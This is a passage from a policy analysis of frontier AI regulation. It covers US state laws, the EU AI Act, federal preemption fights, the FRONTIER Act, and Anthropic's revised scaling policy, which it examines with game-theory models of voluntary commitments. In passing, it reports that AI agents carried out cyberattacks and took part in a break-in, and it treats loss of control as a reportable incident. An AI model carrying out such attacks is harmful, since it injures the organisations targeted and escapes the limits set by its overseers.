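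Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so these powers depend on the Commission noticing a problem. A developer that misjudges a threshold can release the model first and argue about the threshold afterward. Under the Code, the Commission should at least receive the model report around the time of release, so its staff can examine it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover AI used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material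 from December 2, 2026.

### Which parts rise with risk

| | What rises with danger | What stays fixed or follows company size |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A 24-hour deadline when lives are at imminent risk; larger fines for more severe violations, up to the maximum | Framework and assessment duties, which follow revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Larger fines for more severe violations, up to the maximum; the state can also add reporting requirements | Framework duties and disclosure statements |
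| Illinois SB 315 | The same 24-hour deadline and link between fines and severity | Framework duties and annual audits, which follow revenue |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Criteria and registration for assessors and auditors |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction that must match the danger; official power to restrict or withdraw a model | Documentation and copyright duties; the maximum fine |

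In the three states, the law does not become stricter when a model becomes more dangerous. In California, a large developer whose next model could break into a company network unaided would have no new statutory duties. The developer's own framework might require more, since SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", but the law does not require them. The legislature declared in the preamble that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the preamble creates no duty.

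The AI Act comes closer to scaling with risk because greater danger requires stronger safeguards and can justify stronger intervention. But it has only two levels, and a developer in the upper one is the first to judge how much more it must do.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December, only California's SB 53 and the European Commission's powers could be used against a dangerous model. SB 53 had been in effect for eleven months and the Commission's powers for four. New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet because the main duties in their laws had not begun. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 impose no duties on frontier developers.

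No developer appears to have been fined under either law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. But SB 53 penalizes other failures, such as missing or misleading documents, late incident reports and departures from a company's framework, so the state could win a case about the attacks without settling what SB 53's duties require.

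The absence of fines is weak evidence that developers are complying. Much of the information that would reveal a violation of SB 53 is confidential, and the law defines an incident so narrowly that some serious events may go unreported. The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due on January 1, 2027, but neither will name the companies involved.

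## Why is there still no binding national law in the United States or the United Kingdom?

In the United States, the main obstacle has been disagreement over preemption, or whether a national law should override state laws. The White House and much of the technology industry wanted it to, while many supporters of regulation preferred no national law to a weak one that overrode state laws. While Congress argued, the White House relied on executive orders, which a later president can cancel, and on agreements that companies are free to ignore.

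### The 2023 order and the 99 to 1 vote

The federal government briefly had a binding rule. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure that California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because Congress had never put the requirement into a statute.

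Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. He proposed a ten-year moratorium that would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

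Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the amendment that removed the moratorium. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by March 2026 she was proposing a bill that would override state AI laws while adding protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. At least some senators had opposed the moratorium because it offered nothing in return, not because they objected to preemption itself.

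### Executive Order 14365 and the March framework

After losing in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a team of lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states some of the funding from a $42.5 billion broadband program if the administration considered their AI laws "onerous".

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for a state law to conflict with. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the White House could not block state regulation by order alone. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District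 of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

A lawsuit can pressure a legislature even if no judge rules on it. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any ruling, with a version based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

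In a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. The new protections that Lennett lists concern children, energy costs, scams and digital copies of people's voices and faces, and none would require a frontier developer to test for catastrophic risk.

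### Utah's HB 286

The administration also fought state bills directly, including HB 286, by fellow Republican Doug Fiefia, a state representative. The bill would have covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would have required those with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and, for chatbots popular enough to reach many minors, a child protection plan. It would also have required safety incidents to be reported to a state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

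A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The letter had no legal force, and other things may have helped defeat the bill. But HB 286 would have added little to the frontier safety requirements that developers already faced in California, so its burden alone hardly explains why the White House called it "unfixable". The White House seems to have objected to another state regulating frontier developers at all. Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, unseating a state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

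### Voluntary review and the September Accord

Trump's position shifted somewhat after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In early June he signed an order asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. He had put off signing an earlier version in May because he disliked parts of it. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports. A developer can therefore decline the review or release a model despite an unfavorable one.

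Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticizes the secrecy of the federal frontier framework. It argues that the trigger for a review, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should serve only as a first screen, before tests for dangerous abilities and checks for changes made after training.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Bills before Congress contain similar measures, but with penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that skipped its annual audit could owe up to $1 million a day. The Accord imposes no fines, and it applies only to the companies that signed it.

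### The Great American AI Act draft

About two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have put most of its safety duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire a licensed auditor every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

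The draft relied on a single revenue threshold, so a company's duties would not have grown as its models became more dangerous. The transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for the same three years, while keeping their power over how people use AI. The lost power would have covered testing before release, protecting weights and controlling internal use, which all happen during development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have affected two other California laws, one on summaries of training data and part of one on watermarks. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish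 from preemption.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

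The draft's size was also a problem. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its drafters split it up. By mid-September, none of the pieces had reached the House floor.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in became public. The bill has three cumulative tiers, based on the compute, revenue and spending thresholds described earlier.

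| Tier | Duties added | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on the capabilities, uses and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents | None |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Annual audit of compliance with the framework |
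| Very large | Give a licensed verification organization unredacted records at any time | Continuing assessment of whether the precautions are adequate |

The check on very large developers goes further than any of the state laws, because the verifier would judge whether a company's framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test can be lenient. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model could pass if its economic benefits were worth more than that. Yet one in 10,000 years is at the permissive end of the range that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found in the literature for events killing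 at least 1,000 people.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill would also count theft of weights or loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July break-in fell outside this definition than outside California's. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

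*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, calls the bill "risk-based" but says its tiers follow the size of the developer. Danger matters mainly in the verifier's assessment and the emergency orders. The rules could still become stricter over time without another vote in Congress, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set the minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

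According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, that official's many duties would include writing several sets of regulations within 180 days, licensing the verifiers and reviewing their reports.

States would lose less power than under the June draft. Section 9 would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists existing laws as targets, namely California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would probably also have stopped California from adding the independent testing that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

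This narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to go further and leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, also from Trahan's office. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, so if Section 9 took effect at once, they could spend that year under neither set of rules.

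### Trahan's revision of November 19

On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that makes Section 9 a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

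The full text was unpublished as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The wording will matter because "more protective" is hard to apply. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had died. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be much narrower. The law would have to specify whether to compare the two rules clause by clause or as a whole, and who decides.

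### The arguments against binding rules

The broadest objection is competition with China. The March framework says state laws must not work against a national strategy for "global AI dominance", and federal rules could also undermine that strategy if they slowed American developers while Chinese ones carried on. The argument is strongest against a power to delay releases, since an American company could lose its lead in a few months. It is much weaker against requiring companies to publish a framework or hire an auditor, because they can keep working while they do so. Requiring them to protect model weights from theft would even help the United States stay ahead.

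The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the total depends almost entirely on the group's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, whereas only three states have passed frontier safety laws. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If verification cost such a company $30 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add less than 1% to that spending.

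CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better case about conflicting laws. At a panel on December 1, he cited states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small businesses would suffer most. Frontier safety laws have not yet produced such a conflict. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies all three deadlines. The laws could diverge later, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025. At the same panel, Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

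Schruers also said lawmakers must define what an audit would measure before they require one. The ambiguous biology tests described earlier support his point. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by having would-be verifiers propose their own methods, which the Under Secretary would approve and could later reject as obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because it uses specialists' expertise. But the design leaves a new and busy office to decide whether the specialists' methods work. Some audits need no new science, since an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run.

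### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can choose which bills get a hearing, but they can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted on the override, it would take 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

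The floor makes this harder. It should attract Democrats who feared losing state laws, but it removes what the White House and the industry most hoped to get from a federal bill. Congress also has to start again, because H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress in early January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, but by late November his co-author was rewriting the bill.

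Democrats don't agree on one approach either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, while Representative Ted Lieu wants to require a way to shut AI systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Public pressure is real but hard to interpret, because the exit poll mentioned earlier asked about AI and data centers together and so combined views on frontier AI with views on local disputes over electricity and water.

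A narrow law looks more likely than a comprehensive one. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus. But Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive one would. States may act sooner, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

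### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has a respected body for testing frontier AI but no frontier AI statute. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and developers give it access to their models by agreement. The Conservative ministers of the time preferred to rely on existing regulators and feared that early legislation would hold back innovation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the party won a large majority that July, so it had the votes to pass them. But the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The lack of a bill is probably partly because most of the leading developers are American. A strict British law could reduce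 the cooperation the institute depends on, and would put the government at odds with the White House, which opposes mandatory licensing.

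## Why do developers say that voluntary commitments weaken without binding rules?

A company that delays a model to make it safer loses sales and some of its lead, while its competitors lose neither and may release equally dangerous models in the meantime. Some developers conclude that no company can keep a safety promise that puts it at such a disadvantage for long unless the law requires something similar of its rivals. Anthropic has made this argument in the most detail, when explaining why it gave up its own promise to pause.

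### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to stop training or hold back a release if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. GovAI quotes a later description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment covered the absolute risk of Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other companies were selling.

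According to GovAI, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

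The promise therefore depended on competitors well before 2026, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be unconditional. GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, has acknowledged that the company was responsible for that impression.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

The third version, of February 24, 2026, contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now starts from more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by state-backed hackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, and dropped a promise to make an affirmative case for safety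 once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the change weakened only its promises about future models. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its channels for employees to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

The main additions were the risk reports, outside review of some of those reports, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Anthropic had set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for the automated jailbreak search described earlier, with only "moderate confidence" of success, but recorded the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early.

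Later revisions strengthened one check and weakened another. In April, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The company cited sensitive information and its own growth. But it relies on these readers to object if the public version leaves out something important, so the change weakens that check somewhat.

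### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

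The other reason was the lack of government action. Anthropic had expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to require safeguards too. It also expected that governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time they became too demanding for one company. But Anthropic wrote that safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

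This reasoning replaces absolute risk with marginal risk, the danger a company adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Suppose five companies sell models that would give an attacker the same help. If any one of them withdrew its model, the attacker could use the other four. Each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the five together are responsible for all of the danger. Anthropic saw this problem in 2023, when it refused to treat the spread of equally dangerous models as a reason to move its own to a lower safety level.

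Version 3.0 allows the argument under certain conditions. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These conditions make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they do not limit how much absolute risk the company may accept.

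### The commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
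| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument for its own | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
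| Any other situation | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row reflects Anthropic's clarification in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That leaves the decision entirely to the company.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic declared that the company as a whole, not a single model, had met this threshold, so it is debatable whether the first two commitments already apply. Even if they do, Anthropic would not have to delay anything without good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, which it admits in the policy it will often lack.

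Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead also stops applying once a pause has made its lead too small. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead significant if it is longer than two months. If it stops work while its closest rival continues at the same speed, the promise lapses after four months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

No promise covers the case where Anthropic is level with a careless rival. This gap is serious because companies in a close race are the most likely to cut corners.

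### The argument as a game

Game theory can show when a promise would hold without a law. In the table below, two companies must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or proceed. Each pair of numbers gives company A's result first, then company B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

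Company A does not know what company B will do. If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by proceeding. Proceeding is better for A by one point either way. B faces the same choice, so both proceed and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

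A promise to hold back does not change these payoffs unless breaking it brings a large penalty. Even if A is sure that B will hold back, A still has a reason to break its own promise, because it could then get 4.

Suppose that a law imposes a penalty of size p on any company that proceeds. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − p by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 − p by proceeding. Holding back is better in both cases if p is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, A would get 3 instead of 2.5 if B held back, and 0 instead of −0.5 if B proceeded. Both companies would hold back, get 3 each and never pay the penalty. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it, even if it would not accept the same restriction alone.

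A penalty deters violations only if it is likely enough and large enough to outweigh the commercial value of getting ahead. If a regulator caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than twice that value. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a release that brought in $100 million, even if the state's law prohibited that release.

However, companies compete repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible without a law. Suppose each company holds back until the other proceeds, then proceeds in every later round. The company that proceeds first gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round. If each company values a round at least one-third as much as the one before it, the future losses are large enough for both to keep holding back. But each would have to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when internal models are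 secret. The threat of future losses also fails to deter a company that could gain a permanent lead in a single round, which automated research might make possible.

### When assurance is enough

The result changes if getting ahead alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A company might value getting ahead less because a disaster with its model would ruin the company, or because customers prefer careful suppliers.

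| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A proceeds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B proceeds, A still does better to proceed, getting 1 instead of 0. Each company wants to match the other, so no penalty is needed as long as each has good reason to trust the other to hold back. If q is the probability that B holds back, A expects 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from proceeding. Holding back is therefore better when q is more than one-half.

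In this game, an inspector both companies trust could be as useful as a fine. But assurance gets harder to provide as the number of companies grows. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 33%.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in this second game. But if two companies each promise to follow the other, both could wait indefinitely for evidence that the other has moved. A law could solve that problem simply by setting a date on which both must start.

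Nobody knows which game is closer to reality, and Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. A company that believes the dangers are exaggerated may even prefer a race over joint restraint. Such a company would not hold back even if it were assured that its rivals would, and it would probably lobby against a penalty.

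Anthropic's case against pausing alone also depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to the result for a company that holds back while its rival proceeds. If that value were 1.5, holding back would be the better response to a careless rival even in the first game. The true value may be above zero. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because job candidates and customers prefer companies that follow them. He tells new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others, so a company that fell behind would keep some influence.

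He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's racing to stay ahead encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Thezvi thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low for this trade-off to be worthwhile.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky published a longer defence of version 3.0 on the day of its release, in his own name and not Anthropic's. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. He said its main purpose was to correct design flaws in the earlier policy, and he called the lack of regulation old news. This complicates the claim that Anthropic loosened its commitments because Congress had failed to act. In his account, the lack of a law made the old promise unreasonable, but experience with the promise prompted the company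 to replace it.

In 2023 Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind such policies. He says they were meant to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never one of the main aims.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked when its goals were difficult but achievable. Defending models against jailbreaks required cooperation from engineers, customer teams and outside cloud partners, who all had other priorities. Because Anthropic had publicly committed to the goal, the responsible staff could insist on it. He believes the defences would have been much weaker without that commitment.

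The next level required protecting model weights against the best-resourced states. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as severely. The goal was too remote to guide anyone's work, so staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

The old promise also strengthened the incentive to conclude that a model fell just short of a threshold. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt that pressure. The November declaration fits his explanation, since crossing the threshold no longer required a pause by then, though securities law may also have influenced it.

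Karnofsky argues against a company pausing alone because he expects a long "zone of ambiguity", in which tests establish neither safety nor danger. A company that paused during this period would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he does not think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

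He also wanted to make the change early. If Anthropic had waited until a model crossed the line and then invoked the escape clause, other companies might have learned that they could abandon safety commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

### The objections

Many people had valued the old promise because Anthropic made it alone. A company's promise to be only as careful as its competitors adds little if they all promise the same thing. Some critics said Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

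Critics also see the pressure Karnofsky describes as a sign that the promise was working, since a commitment to pause is supposed to put pressure on a company whose safeguards are not ready. The distorted risk assessments are a real problem, but Anthropic could have given the decision to an outsider instead of removing the commitment to pause.

The change also damages trust. In the second game, a company holds back only if it believes its rival will do the same. Anthropic has now shown that it will rewrite a promise when keeping it looks too burdensome, so its rivals have less reason to rely on the next one. Karnofsky points out that the revision took a year of hard work, which is some protection against impulsive changes. That protection is far weaker than a law, because the company's own leaders still decide whether to change the promise.

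GovAI argues that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted action on the wider problem. A risk report that finds the danger too high but justifies releasing the model anyway would not cause the same reaction. This view has some support from events in 2026, when President Trump's June order on voluntary reviews came about two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. But the model's hacking ability may have alarmed officials more than Anthropic's restraint did, and the order produced no binding rule. Withholding one model is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

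Other companies may also copy Anthropic's retreat. Eleven have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, many of them modeled on Anthropic's. GovAI fears that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding risk reports or roadmaps, while Karnofsky hopes that they will copy the whole policy. He concedes that nothing in its text forces a company to write a good risk report, and he relies on outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass companies that write poor ones.

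Finally, the argument suits the company making it, since a business that wants to keep selling models will readily believe that stopping would be bad for the world. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The argument may still be true, but outsiders should judge Anthropic partly by whether it supports rules that would work against its own interests.

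### GovAI's verdict and the duty to seek regulation

The two GovAI researchers who assessed version 3.0, writing in a personal capacity, began with a rather negative view of it and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later invoked the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which they consider the best choice. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice.

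These critics still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than other critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. The collective action problem may therefore justify dropping the most burdensome promises, but it does not explain why Anthropic left out easier ones.

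GovAI's most important criticism follows from Anthropic's own reasoning. A company that believes companies cannot solve the problem alone, and that existing laws are inadequate, should press hard for stronger laws. In March 2026, GovAI's researchers thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning implied, though they acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. Anthropic has since called for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. By the logic of the first game, any such proposal should be judged mainly by whether its penalties would outweigh what Anthropic itself could gain by going ahead.

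No law or matching promise from its rivals required Anthropic to delay training in late November, and its argument treats such a step as very damaging to a company. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not clearly punish it. The delay was limited, however. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller internal research continued and would make up some of the lost time, although Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. He still said that only a law could secure widespread compliance. A short delay by a leading company is consistent with that view, because the two-company game predicts trouble when holding back means losing the lead.

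## Does the record support that explanation?

Anthropic's explanation is that strict promises are unsustainable when competitors face no binding standard. If that is right, other developers should have attached similar conditions to their own promises, companies should rarely accept a costly delay alone, and a law that binds all of them should stop the retreat. AI regulation is too young to test the last prediction properly, but the nuclear power and chemical industries have decades of experience with self-regulation.

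### The adjustment clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, published ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

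OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without meeting those conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's poorly protected model could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards for its next release without announcing it.

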